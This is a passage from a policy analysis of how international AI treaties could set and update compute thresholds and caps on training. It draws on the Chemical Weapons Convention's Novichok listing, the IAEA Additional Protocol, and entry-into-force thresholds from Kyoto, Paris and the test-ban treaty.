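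That gap might be tolerable for reporting, but an opt-out from a cap on training would do much more harm. If the United States rejected a lower cap, Chinese developers who obeyed it would fall behind American ones, and China would want to reject it too. The health procedure makes this harder to manage because governments can wait until the last moment. The United States announced its rejection one day before the deadline, leaving other states almost no time to reconsider. An AI treaty with an opt-out would need at least a second, shorter objection window after the first closes, so that each government knows which rivals have rejected a cap before its own silence counts as consent. Even then, the lower cap could end up binding only countries whose developers were far below it.

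## How the chemical and nuclear weapons treaties were strengthened without being amended

The health rules let each state reject a change, but the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention does not. Its parties can add a substance to the treaty's lists in about a year, and the addition binds all of them. After inspectors uncovered a hidden nuclear weapons programme in Iraq in 1991, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) wrote a standard agreement on stricter inspections but left each state to decide whether to enter into it. At least one draft AI agreement cites both approaches as precedents, though they solve different problems.

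### Amendments and technical changes in the chemical weapons treaty

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons, and 193 states belong to it. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that they comply. The ban covers any toxic chemical unless someone holds it for a permitted purpose such as medicine, a principle known as the general-purpose criterion. Three lists, called schedules, determine which chemicals states have to declare and which sites inspectors visit. Schedule 1 has the strictest rules and contains substances such as sarin that have few or no uses except as weapons.

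Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention makes an ordinary amendment very difficult. At least a third of the parties must first support holding a special conference. At the conference, a majority of all the parties must vote for the amendment, and none may vote against it. The amendment takes effect only when every state that voted for it has ratified it. It then binds all parties, including those that abstained or did not attend.

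The parties can change the annexes through an easier procedure than amendment if the change concerns only administrative or technical matters. All changes to the schedules use this procedure. The drafters excluded the rules on challenge inspections, in which one party demands a search of a site in another at short notice, so changing those rules requires a full amendment.

The table sets the time limits for a technical change beside the dates of the best-known case, the listing of Novichok nerve agents.

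| Step | Time limit | Novichok proposal by the United States, Canada and the Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| A party sends a proposal to the OPCW's Director-General | None | 16 October 2018 |
| The Director-General evaluates its consequences | 60 days after receiving it | 14 December 2018 |
| The Executive Council recommends adoption or rejection | 90 days after receiving it | 14 January 2019 |
| Any party may object to the recommendation | 90 days after receiving the recommendation | 9 April 2019, by Russia |
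| If a party objects, the Conference decides | Its next session | 27 November 2019 |
| The Director-General notifies all parties | None | 10 December 2019 |
| The change enters into force | 180 days after notification, unless the Council or Conference sets another period | 7 June 2020 |

The Director-General's 60-day review and the Council's 90-day review run at the same time, so an uncontested change can take effect about a year after a state proposes it. Governments don't have to ratify the change and can't opt out of it. The Council has 41 members, about a fifth of the parties, and its recommendation becomes final for every party if none objects.

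If a party objects to a proposal, the decision passes to the annual Conference of the States Parties as a matter of substance. Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires the Conference to seek consensus and, if there is none, to wait 24 hours and then vote. The proposal passes if two-thirds of the parties present and voting support it.

The parties had used the procedure for smaller matters, such as letting Libya turn a former weapons plant into a medicine factory. Until 2019 they had never used it to change the schedules.

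### The Novichok listing

On 4 March 2018 Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter fell ill in Salisbury, England. Someone had poisoned them with a Novichok, one of several families of nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed during the Cold War. Both survived. In late June Charlie Rowley found a discarded perfume bottle in nearby Amesbury, and his partner Dawn Sturgess sprayed its contents on her wrists. She died nine days later. Britain accused Russia, which denied involvement and has always denied researching or producing these agents.

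Western governments knew about Novichoks by the 1990s. Costanzi and Koblentz (2020), in *Updating the CWC*, explain that these governments did not mention them during the treaty negotiations because they did not want to reveal their sources or publicise a new class of weapon. The original schedules therefore left Novichoks out. Using one was still illegal under the general-purpose criterion, but no state had to declare a laboratory that made them.

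The American, Canadian and Dutch proposal would have added two Novichok families to Schedule 1, including the one that reportedly contained the Salisbury agent. Six weeks later Russia submitted a rival list of five groups, which covered only part of the same two families but added one other Novichok and some carbamates. These carbamates attack the nervous system in a similar way to Novichoks but have a different chemical structure, and the United States had studied them as possible weapons. The OPCW's secretariat found that the fifth group did not meet the treaty's criteria for Schedule 1.

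The Council recommended the western proposal by consensus, although Russia dissociated itself from the decision. According to McLeish, in *Use of novichok agents*, no Council member had done this before, and the gesture was largely symbolic. Six weeks later the Council declined to recommend the Russian list because members disagreed about the fifth group. Russia then objected to the western proposal, only a few days before its 90 days to object ran out, and on the same day Burundi objected to the rejection of the Russian list. Both lists therefore went to the November conference.

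Russia's Foreign Ministry called the western proposal "clearly substandard from a scientific point of view" and said one of its chemicals was theoretical, as Sanders-Zakre reported in *Russia Challenges Changes to CWC*. Britain's ambassador called the objection a cynical attempt to weaken the OPCW. Russia wanted to merge the two lists into one compromise text, but the western sponsors insisted on separate decisions. In September Russia dropped its fifth group after several rounds of talks between the four governments, according to OPCW's *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019).

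The Conference adopted both lists on 27 November with a single fall of the gavel, according to CBW Events' *Conclusion of the general debate and the Schedule amendment decision(s)* (2019). The changes bound every party from 7 June 2020, nearly twenty months after the first proposal. If nobody had objected, the western list would have taken effect in about October 2019, so Russia's objection delayed it by roughly eight months.

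### Why Russia did not block it

Russia could delay the listing, but it could not veto it and would probably have lost a vote. In June 2018 the parties had voted 82 to 24, over Russia's opposition, to let the OPCW name whoever was responsible for a chemical attack, as al-bab's *Ban on chemical weapons is reinforced by today's crucial vote* (2018) reported. Two days after the Novichok decision, Russia lost another vote, 106 to 19, on a budget that funded the work of identifying those responsible. In *Statement by Mr. O.N.Ryazantsev* (2019), the head of Russia's delegation complained that the OPCW was abandoning consensus and taking illegitimate decisions by vote, but said he expected both lists to pass by consensus.

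Russia could also point to a gain from the agreement. Its ambassador, Alexander Shulgin, told reporters that the schedules now included several hundred substances developed and patented as weapons in the United States, according to Diplomat Magazine's *Ambassador Shulgin's conclusions after the 24th Conference of States Parties*. Even without that gain, blocking the western list would have been awkward for Russia because it said it had never made Novichoks.

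The listing also placed little burden on Russia. Costanzi and Koblentz point out that a state does not have to declare a facility it has already dismantled, and in April 2018 Russia had announced that it would demolish the centre at Shikhany where, according to former Soviet scientists, the agents were developed. Other countries faced little burden either, because the OPCW's scientific advisers reportedly found no peaceful use for Novichoks. Countries would presumably find it harder to agree to move a common industrial chemical to a stricter schedule.

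The new entries soon proved incomplete. Costanzi and Koblentz had warned in April 2020 that a further Novichok family remained outside the schedules. That August someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, and OPCW analysis found an agent that resembled two of the new entries but was not in the schedules. Its use was still illegal under the general-purpose criterion.

### The gap that Iraq's programme exposed

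The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) requires states without nuclear weapons to conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The state reports its nuclear material, and inspectors check that none is missing. The agreement covers all nuclear material in the country, but for decades inspectors mostly visited agreed points in facilities the state had declared.

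Iraq joined the NPT in 1969, and the IAEA regularly inspected its declared material at the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with special powers from the UN Security Council found that Iraq had been trying to enrich uranium by several methods at undeclared sites. It had done some of this work in buildings at Tuwaitha that the IAEA's regular inspectors had no routine right to enter.

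Amending the NPT was hardly practical. An amendment needs approval from a majority of the parties, including all five nuclear powers the treaty recognises and every party on the IAEA's Board of Governors at the time. Even if approved, it binds only the states that ratify it.

The IAEA instead sorted the possible remedies by their legal basis. Its Board concluded that existing agreements already allowed some of them, such as taking environmental samples where inspectors had access. Swabs from a wall can pick up traces of enriched uranium long after enrichment has stopped. The agreements also allowed special inspections at undeclared places, but a state could still refuse inspectors entry, as North Korea did in 1993.

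The remaining measures needed new consent from states. In June 1996 the Board set up a committee, open to all IAEA members, to draft a model text. Governments with large civil nuclear industries, including Germany and Japan, worried about commercial secrets and wanted the nuclear powers to accept some inspections as well. The committee finished in April 1997, and the Board approved the Model Additional Protocol on 15 May, less than a year after setting up the committee.

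### What the Additional Protocol requires

The Board's approval did not bind any state. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Additional Protocol* (2021) describes each protocol as a legal document between the IAEA and an individual state that gives inspectors more authority than the state's safeguards agreement does. If a state without nuclear weapons accepts any measure in the model, it has to accept them all, which prevents the different versions that repeated amendments can produce. The five nuclear powers could choose which measures to accept.

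| Subject | Main rule under a comprehensive safeguards agreement | What the protocol adds |
|---|---|---|
| Materials | Report nuclear material and its movements | Report uranium mines and some kinds of nuclear waste |
| Research | Report work that uses nuclear material | Report certain research on nuclear fuel even if it uses no nuclear material |
| Equipment | No general duty to report | Report the manufacture of items such as centrifuge parts, and exports of listed equipment |
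| Buildings | Give design details of nuclear facilities | Describe every building on a nuclear site |
| Plans | Report planned facilities | Report general plans for the next ten years |
| Access | Admit inspectors to agreed points | Admit them anywhere on a nuclear site and to other relevant places, usually at 24 hours' notice |
| Samples | Allow them where inspectors already have access | Allow them at other places that the IAEA specifies |

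Inspectors can give as little as two hours' notice for a building on a site where they are already working. A state may ask for "managed access", which lets it cover equipment or switch off screens to protect secrets, as long as inspectors can still answer the question they came to investigate.

These powers affect what the IAEA can conclude about a country. According to Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024(2) IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* (2024), 134 states had both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol in force at the end of 2022. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 74 of them. It was still evaluating whether the other 60 had any undeclared material or activity, and could confirm only that the material they had declared was in peaceful use. Without a protocol, the IAEA seldom has enough information to conclude more than that.

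### Which states have accepted it

According to IAEA figures, 144 states had a protocol in force at the end of June 2025, including 138 with comprehensive safeguards agreements. The other six are the five nuclear powers in the NPT and India, which never joined that treaty.

Some states brought their additional protocols into force much faster than others. The IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* shows that Australia signed its protocol on the day the Board approved it in September 1997 and brought it into force that December. Albania took almost six years after signing to bring its protocol into force. The Board approved Algeria's protocol in 2004, but Algeria did not sign it until 2018 and had not brought it into force by the end of 2024.

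At that point 47 states had a comprehensive agreement but no protocol, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. Many of them have little or no nuclear material, but a few have significant nuclear programmes or ambitions:

- Brazil enriches uranium and is developing a nuclear-powered submarine. It opposes making a voluntary protocol the standard for safeguards, as Hiroshima for Peace reports, and has long argued that the nuclear powers should disarm before asking others to accept more.
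- Argentina has generally moved together with Brazil. The two countries inspect each other through a joint agency, which they regard as an adequate safeguard.
- Egypt objects to new duties while Israel remains outside the NPT.
- Saudi Arabia plans nuclear power stations, and its crown prince said in 2018 that the country would seek a bomb if Iran got one. It has accepted fuller inspections in one respect. In 2024, IAEA records show, it gave up an arrangement that had exempted it from most routine checks because it held so little nuclear material.

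Supporters of the protocol have tried to make it compulsory in practice. In 2011 the main exporters of nuclear technology agreed to require buyers of enrichment equipment to adopt it, with an exception written to suit Argentina and Brazil. A draft final document for an NPT review conference, quoted by Hiroshima for Peace, still called concluding a protocol "the sovereign decision of any State".

### Iran's provisional application

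Iran signed a protocol in December 2003, after the discovery of its secret enrichment work, and applied it without ratifying it. Iran stopped applying it in early 2006, when the IAEA's Board referred the country to the Security Council. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with six world powers, Iran agreed to apply the protocol provisionally again and, about eight years later, to ask its parliament to ratify it.

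Iran began applying the Additional Protocol in January 2016, though the protocol never formally entered into force there. The United States left the nuclear deal in 2018 and reimposed sanctions, and Iran suspended the protocol in February 2021 at its parliament's direction, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes. The IAEA then lost track of how many centrifuges Iran was making, because the basic safeguards agreement does not require a state to report them.

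Provisional application gave inspectors five years of access they would not otherwise have had, but it also let Iran withdraw that access relatively easily when the deal behind it collapsed. Ratification would have made the suspension a clearer breach of law, but probably would not have prevented it.

Since then even the basic inspections have been disrupted. After Israeli and American attacks on its nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran restricted co-operation with the IAEA. That November the agency's director general said inspectors were back at many of the facilities the attacks had not damaged, but full inspections had not resumed (IAEA, 2025). The United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026. In June Iran's foreign ministry said co-operation would continue on the same principles, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Iran Will Continue to Cooperate With IAEA on Same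 Principles* (2026).

### A compute limit under the chemical weapons procedure

The chemical weapons procedure suits the lists and numbers in an AI treaty. Suppose the thirty states put their reporting threshold in an annex and copied Article XV of the chemical weapons treaty. A party could propose lowering the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a technical secretariat would have 60 days to evaluate the change, and a small council would make a recommendation. If no party objected, the lower threshold would bind all thirty states about a year after the proposal.

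One objection would move the decision to the full conference, where delegates would judge the change partly on politics. The United States could not veto the change or opt out of it, but it could cause a delay like the one in 2019. An eight-month delay matters more for AI than for nerve agents because compute thresholds go out of date quickly. The drafters could limit the delay by requiring a special session within a month of any objection, and by shortening the 180-day wait for changes that only lower a reporting threshold.

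An objecting state could also use the delay to bargain. Russia obtained a separate list that included chemicals studied in the United States. A government that disliked a lower compute threshold might likewise accept it in return for a rule that mainly affected its rival, such as a duty to report the use of smuggled chips. Such trades would make the process less technical, but they could keep a leading state in the treaty.

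The Novichok case is still weak evidence that such a state would obey a limit that hurt it, because Russia did not give up anything it admitted to having.

The general-purpose criterion may be as useful to AI drafters as the procedure. A treaty could require developers to report any training run they expect to produce a dangerous capability, however little computation it uses. The FLOP threshold would then trigger reporting automatically, and would leave less of a gap if the figure became outdated. The criterion would be harder to apply to AI than to chemicals. The chemical ban depends on the purpose for which someone holds a substance, which the holder normally knows, but a developer may not know what a general-purpose model can do until after training it.

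### Data-centre inspections under a nuclear-style protocol

A conference can change a number by vote, but it cannot easily give foreign inspectors the right to enter private buildings in a country whose law does not allow it. The drafters of the chemical weapons treaty recognised this and kept challenge inspections out of the quick procedure. Inspections need a different procedure, such as a protocol, which gives each government time to change its law before it consents.

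The nuclear protocol's measures also fit AI fairly well. If inspectors could check only the training runs a state declared, a developer could train a model in a data centre the inspectors never visited, much as Iraq enriched uranium outside its declared facilities. An AI protocol could require states to report where large numbers of advanced chips are, who makes and buys them, and what each building on a data-centre site contains. Inspectors could visit at short notice. Managed access would let a company protect its model's parameters while inspectors examined records of how it had used its chips.

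The main difficulty would be getting the most important states to join. Most of the 47 states outside the nuclear protocol matter little to its purpose, but an AI protocol without the United States or China would leave out most of the relevant data centres. The NPT reserves its heaviest inspections for states without nuclear weapons, whereas an AI treaty would have to apply them to the states furthest ahead in AI. The American record on the nuclear protocol is not encouraging. The United States signed its own version in 1998, brought it into force only in January 2009, and kept the right to exclude inspectors from anything of direct importance to national security.

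The parties could reduce this problem by making inspections a condition of membership from the start. The NPT requires the basic safeguards agreement but leaves the Additional Protocol optional. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor counted 188 states without nuclear weapons at the end of 2024. All but four had the basic agreement in force, but 51 did not have both the agreement and the protocol in force. However, compulsory inspections would also give a leading AI state a reason to stay out of the treaty.

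## Entry-into-force thresholds: who must join before anyone is bound

If a leading AI state stays out of a treaty, the entry-into-force threshold determines whether the treaty binds anyone else. A low threshold lets a few willing states bring the treaty into force quickly. The Council of Europe's AI convention needs five ratifications and a CCW protocol needs twenty, and neither depends on any particular state. A high threshold delays entry into force, but it keeps states that ratify early from being bound before their main rivals are.

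That protection matters most for a cap on training, where a state that moved first could fall behind its rivals. A high threshold could make a cap easier to ratify, since a parliament could approve it knowing that it would not take effect until the other side had approved it too. But any state whose ratification is required can block the treaty by doing nothing, or demand concessions for joining.

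### What happened under five thresholds

Some treaties count states, while others also require those states to account for a minimum share of the activity the treaty regulates.

| Treaty | Threshold | Adopted | Entered into force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | 11 ratifications, covering two-thirds of 1986 consumption of the controlled chemicals | 16 September 1987 | 1 January 1989 |
| Kyoto Protocol | 55 parties, including developed countries with 55 percent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions | 11 December 1997 | 16 February 2005 |
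| Paris Agreement | 55 parties with 55 percent of world greenhouse gas emissions | 12 December 2015 | 4 November 2016 |
| Doha Amendment to the Kyoto Protocol | Three-quarters of the Kyoto parties | 8 December 2012 | 31 December 2020 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 44 named states | 10 September 1996 | Not in force |

The drafters of the Montreal Protocol wanted the main users of CFCs to join before the limits began. The United States first pushed for a rule that countries with about 90 percent of world consumption had to join, which would have let any country with more than a tenth, probably including Japan, delay the protocol alone. The threshold adopted was two-thirds, and no country consumed enough to delay the protocol alone, which would have taken more than a third. The protocol entered into force on the earliest date its text allowed.

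The Kyoto Protocol, which set emission limits for developed countries, shows how a share threshold can give a state more power than its own share suggests. The United States, which had 36.1 percent of the relevant emissions, announced in 2001 that it would not ratify. The other countries had 63.9 percent, so the protocol could still reach the 55 percent threshold. But without Russia's 17.4 percent, the rest had only 46.5 percent, so the American refusal gave Russia a veto.

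Russia made good use of its leverage over the Kyoto Protocol's entry into force. In 2001 the other parties roughly doubled the amount of carbon absorbed by its forests that it could count toward its emissions target. In May 2004 the European Union settled its terms for Russia to join the World Trade Organization, and President Putin said the same day that Russia would speed up ratification. Russia ratified the protocol that November, and it entered into force 90 days later.

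The Paris Agreement has a similar formula but took less than eleven months to enter into force. China had about 20 percent of the emissions counted and the United States about 18 percent, so the two together could not have blocked it, and both joined on the same day in September 2016. Ratifying was also easy because each country sets its own target, which probably explains the speed more than the threshold does.

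The Doha Amendment set new emission limits for the years 2013 to 2020, but it became binding only on the last day of that period. It needed 144 acceptances from the 192 Kyoto parties. Only about forty of those parties had targets under it, so most of the acceptances had to come from governments without targets, which had little reason to hurry. The parties had agreed that states could apply the amendment provisionally or carry it out under their own laws in the meantime, and the EU did so, but the amendment itself was not yet binding.

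An attempt to lower the compute threshold could stall in the same way. If the change required acceptance by three-quarters of the thirty states with the reporting rule, 23 would have to accept it, and 28 of the thirty have no frontier developer.

### The test-ban treaty's named states

The test-ban treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions. It enters into force only after 44 listed states have all ratified it. These states took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear reactors, according to IAEA records. Britain, China and Russia insisted on a list that included India, Israel and Pakistan, because they did not want to give up testing while those three remained free to test.

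India objected that other states had no right to make the treaty depend on its consent, and it blocked consensus on the text in Geneva. Australia then took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3 with the threshold unchanged. India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, and in 2023 Russia withdrew its ratification, citing the US failure to ratify.

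Russia's withdrawal shows a weakness of very high thresholds. A treaty that is not in force does not bind the states that have ratified it, so they can easily withdraw. The test-ban treaty's ratifiers also can't waive the requirement that every listed state ratify, though they may meet to discuss how to speed up the process.

The treaty has still done some good. A preparatory organisation runs a worldwide network of stations that detect explosions, and only North Korea is known to have tested a nuclear weapon between 1999 and 2025. But the organisation cannot send inspectors to a suspected test site until the treaty enters into force. An AI treaty with inspections would lose more from such a delay, because its members could learn much less from outside a data centre.

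The Chemical Weapons Convention carried the opposite risk. It needed 65 ratifications from any states, and when Hungary supplied the 65th in October 1996, setting entry into force for 29 April 1997, neither the United States nor Russia had ratified. American supporters warned the Senate that the country would have no say in setting up the inspectorate and that its chemical companies would face trade restrictions. The Senate approved the convention on 24 April, and Russia ratified in November. A low threshold can thus pressure a large state by giving it a deadline. The deadline worked on the United States, which had helped write the treaty and was already destroying its chemical weapons, so a deadline might do much less to move a government that opposed an AI cap from the start.

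### Conditions that apply before a text is adopted or signed

Two recent UN treaties have thresholds that apply earlier in the process. One of them, the UN convention on cybercrime, needs 40 ratifications to enter into force. Article 62, in the text published by the Council of the European Union, requires at least 60 parties before their conference can consider any supplementary protocol for adoption. The conference must then try to reach consensus, and can vote by a two-thirds majority only as a last resort. With exactly 60 parties present and voting, 40 could adopt a protocol, which would bind only the parties that joined it.

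The 60-party rule presumably exists to stop a small group of early members from writing additions before others join. It may prevent any additions for some time. Vietnam News Agency's *Vietnam promotes global participation in UN Convention against Cybercrime* reports that 72 countries signed at the opening ceremony in October 2025, but Vietnam was only the third to ratify, in April 2026.

The rule does not stop governments from drafting protocols. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) describes the proposals that states have already submitted to the committee that negotiated the convention. China wants to criminalize intentionally spreading false information with AI, and Russia's much longer list includes the criminal use of AI. The EU, Britain, Norway and New Zealand first want evidence that existing law leaves a gap. Anjum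 and Abdalla share their caution, because the convention already applies to crimes committed with new technologies and nobody has yet seen how it works in practice.

A government that dislikes these proposals could help keep the number of parties below 60 by not ratifying the convention. But if 60 others ratified anyway, it would have no vote on the protocol.

Using the cybercrime rule for AI would let experts finish a draft while membership grows. But a rule that only counts parties would do little to protect the leading states. Sixty states could join an AI framework convention and then adopt a protocol on training, even if none of them were frontier developers.

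The World Health Assembly adopted the World Health Organization's Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, but states cannot even sign it until the assembly also adopts an annex on sharing pathogens. The annex would set out how countries hand over samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens, and what vaccines, tests and treatments they get in return. Governments can start ratifying only after that, and the agreement needs 60 ratifications to enter into force.

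The annex was due in May 2026, but Health Policy Watch's *Member States Support Extending Talks on Pandemic Agreement Annex, Propose New ‘Method’* reports that all governments supported extending the talks. They were still negotiating on 13 November, when they reaffirmed their aim of finishing in time for the May 2027 assembly, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). So at least two years will pass between the agreement's adoption and its first signature.

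Developing countries had good reason to want this condition, because without it they might have committed to sharing samples before knowing what they would receive. But the condition also means that a dispute over one subject holds up the rest of the agreement, including parts that governments already agree on. The drafters of an AI treaty might adopt a general text and leave the compute threshold to an annex. If they also made signature wait for the annex, they would postpone the hardest negotiation, and nothing could enter into force in the meantime.

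### Which share of compute requires which state

An AI protocol could copy the Montreal and Kyoto method by requiring ratification from states that together hold at least a share T of the world's AI computing power. A state with a share s could then block the protocol alone if T is greater than 1 − s, because all the other states together hold only 1 − s. The same applies to a group of states if s is their combined share.

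*Geopolitics of AI*, a collection by the research group Epoch AI, gives the latest estimate of where AI computing power is located, based on customs and production records. It reported in October 2026 that 72 percent of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 had ended up in the United States, about 10 percent in China (including chips China makes itself), and about 18 percent in all other countries combined.

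On those figures, the United States can block entry into force alone if T is above 28 percent, while China can do so only if T is above 90 percent. If both refused, the rest of the world could meet a threshold of at most 18 percent. Any single share threshold high enough to require China will also require the United States, because the American share is larger.

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) give somewhat different figures in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. In their dataset of about 500 large AI systems, the United States had about 75 percent of total performance in March 2025 and China had 15 percent. They estimate that the dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity, but believe the distribution is broadly representative.

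Counting by owner instead of location lowers China's share. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the computing power of leading AI chips at the end of 2025. It also estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent, so the American total must be at least that high. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that by 2031 China will have about 15 percent, Europe 5 percent and the remaining countries 11 percent, which leaves about 69 percent for the United States.

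| Measure | US share | China's share | T that requires the US | T that requires China too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips supplied since 2022, by location (Epoch AI) | 72% | 10% | Above 28% | Above 90% |
| Known AI supercomputers, by location, March 2025 (Pilz and colleagues) | 75% | 15% | Above 25% | Above 85% |
| Chips by owner, end of 2025 (Epoch AI) | At least 71% | 5% | Above 29%, perhaps lower | Above 95% |
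| Forecast for 2031 (Europe 2031) | 69% | 15% | Above 31% | Above 85% |

A threshold from a third to 85 percent therefore requires the United States but not China, whichever estimate the drafters use. That range includes the two-thirds in the Montreal Protocol and the 55 percent in the climate treaties. If the thirty states copied the Paris formula for a cap on training, the cap could bind the United States without restricting Chinese developers. The US Senate would be very unlikely to approve that. The United States would also satisfy a 55 percent share by itself, so nearly all the other ratifications would count only towards the required number of states.

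To make China's ratification necessary through a share threshold alone, the drafters would have to set it above 90 percent on the first measure, which would also require many other countries to join. If T were 92 percent, the United States and China would supply 82 percentage points, and other countries would have to supply 10 of the remaining 18. A group of medium-sized states with a little over 8 percent between them could then block the treaty even if both leading powers had ratified it.

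### Measuring the shares

The drafters would first have to decide what it means for a state to "hold" computing power. They could go by where the chips are, which suits a rule about data centres because the host government can send inspectors into the building, or by who owns them, which suits a rule about companies. As Pilz and colleagues point out, neither shows who is using the chips, because customers can rent many of these systems remotely.

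This matters most for China. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that in November 2026 about a fifth of the computing power available to Chinese companies was in data centres abroad, particularly in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk's April estimate, made before it built a new model, was more than a third. If a Chinese developer rents chips in Malaysia, a count by location credits them to Malaysia, whose ratification would then help bring the treaty into force even if China stayed out. A US rule of 16 November requires a licence to supply chips to foreign data centres that give Chinese companies more than a small amount of computing power. If officials enforce it, the gap between the measures may narrow.

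Smuggling adds more uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents (each the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip) reached China illegally through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total. Epoch's figures by owner exclude smuggled chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes two separate estimates of the national total, both roughly 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but its researchers were confident only that this was right to within a factor of ten.

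Countries report their own greenhouse gas emissions under agreed methods, whereas these compute estimates come from private researchers using public records. Governments probably wouldn't let a research group's estimates determine when a treaty binds them. They could ask each state to declare its own total, but a state might overstate its total to gain blocking power or understate it to hide its capacity. The drafters would need some way to check the declarations, so part of the inspection system would have to exist before the treaty that creates it takes effect.

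### How quickly the shares change

National shares of computing power can change a lot while states are still ratifying. Banyan Hill's investment newsletter, *Chart of the Week*, uses Epoch's data to report that the United States received 60 to 63 percent of new AI computing power each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72 percent in 2025 and 78 percent in the first half of 2026. In data collected by Pilz and colleagues, China's share was near 40 percent in early 2022 and 15 percent three years later, although patchy coverage may explain part of the drop. If those figures are accurate, China could have blocked entry into force alone under any threshold above 60 percent in early 2022, but only under one above 85 percent three years later.

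Earlier drafters avoided this problem by fixing the figures in advance. The Montreal Protocol used consumption in 1986, the Kyoto Protocol used emissions in 1990, and the Paris Agreement used the latest numbers that countries had reported by the day of adoption. An AI treaty could likewise include an annex listing national shares, showing which combinations of states would meet the threshold.

A fixed table goes out of date faster for AI. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months between 2019 and 2025. If the world's computing capacity doubled every year, the chips counted in the table would provide only an eighth of the total after three years, and the states that met the threshold on paper might no longer have most of the computing power. The table could also understate newcomers. Epoch AI's list of AI clusters includes a five-gigawatt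 campus planned in Abu Dhabi for 2030, but the United Arab Emirates would hardly appear in a table from 2025.

Recalculating the shares each year would keep them accurate, but then states could not tell in advance what would bring the treaty into force. A government might ratify believing that the treaty could not take effect without its rival's consent, then find a year later that it had.

### Naming the required states

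Drafters of an AI protocol could avoid measurement by naming the states whose ratification they need. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty required ratification by the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and any forty other states, and it entered into force about twenty months after it opened for signature. The list left out France and China, which also had nuclear weapons and did not join until 1992. Had the treaty required all five nuclear powers, it would probably have taken more than twenty years to enter into force.

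The Non-Proliferation Treaty required ratification by three named governments that wanted the treaty, while the test-ban treaty required it from every state whose absence concerned any of the others. For an AI cap, a clause could require ratification by the United States, China and perhaps ten other unnamed states. This would assure the two leading states that neither would be bound before the other, which a threshold set at a 55 or 67 percent share cannot guarantee, and no third country could delay entry into force. Naming the two states would also be more transparent than choosing a 92 percent threshold to produce the same result.

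Naming the governments that must ratify would make it obvious how much each could demand. Russia bargained for forest carbon credits and better trade terms when the Kyoto Protocol could not enter into force without it, and the United States or China could ask for much more, such as changes to export controls. The named governments may also wait for each other to ratify, as China has long seemed to do with the United States over the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.

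A waiver clause can let willing states be bound before a treaty's entry-into-force threshold is met. The 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons in Latin America and the Caribbean, was to take full effect only when every state in the region had joined and the outside powers had accepted its protocols. But any ratifying state could waive those conditions and be bound at once. Most did, so the treaty operated among them from the late 1960s, although Brazil and Chile waived the conditions only in 1994 and Cuba ratified only in 2002. The same clause in an AI treaty would let Britain or Japan accept a cap early without forcing China to accept it before the United States did.

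The drafters could also set different thresholds for different duties. The reporting rule could take effect after five or ten ratifications, since early members would risk little by reporting to each other. The cap could sit in a separate protocol that takes effect only once both the United States and China ratify it. This would work best if the reporting rule were useful without those two states, but at present it would produce few reports without them.

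A threshold governs only when a treaty starts to bind. Under Article 55 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty does not end just because its membership later falls below the number it needed to enter into force, unless the treaty provides otherwise. The United States left the Paris Agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026, and the agreement continued to bind the others throughout. If one leading state withdrew from a cap on training, its rival would want its own duties to stop. The treaty could suspend the cap when a named state's withdrawal took effect, after a notice period long enough for the others to prepare. Finke recommends four months, because that is about how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken.

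## Proposals for an AI framework convention with a safety protocol

States that want a reporting rule to start early and a cap on training to follow later have to decide which duties belong in the main treaty and which can wait for a protocol. Two works from 2024 discuss that choice for AI in general. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, by Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, proposes keeping the main treaty general and putting the duties on dangerous AI in a separate safety protocol. Villalobos and Maas would write some of those duties into the main treaty, partly because protocols often take years to arrive.

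### The CIGI convention and its nine possible protocols

Duncan Cass-Beggs, Stephen Clare, Dawn Dimowo and Zaheed Kara wrote their proposal at the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian research institute. Their convention would commit states to "beneficial, safe and inclusive" AI and to general principles, such as that joint action should be strong enough to work but intrude on sovereignty as little as possible. It would also create a conference of the parties. The paper suggests leaving other institutions to the protocols so that states can agree on the convention quickly.

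| Aim | Possible protocols |
|---|---|
| Share the benefits of AI | Access to AI tools and skills; use of AI for global public goods; sharing of the economic gains |
| Reduce global risks | Public safety; concentration of power; AI persuasion and freedom of thought; military use |
| Make decisions together | Decisions on future AI that affect everyone; worldwide discussion of human-level and sentient AI |

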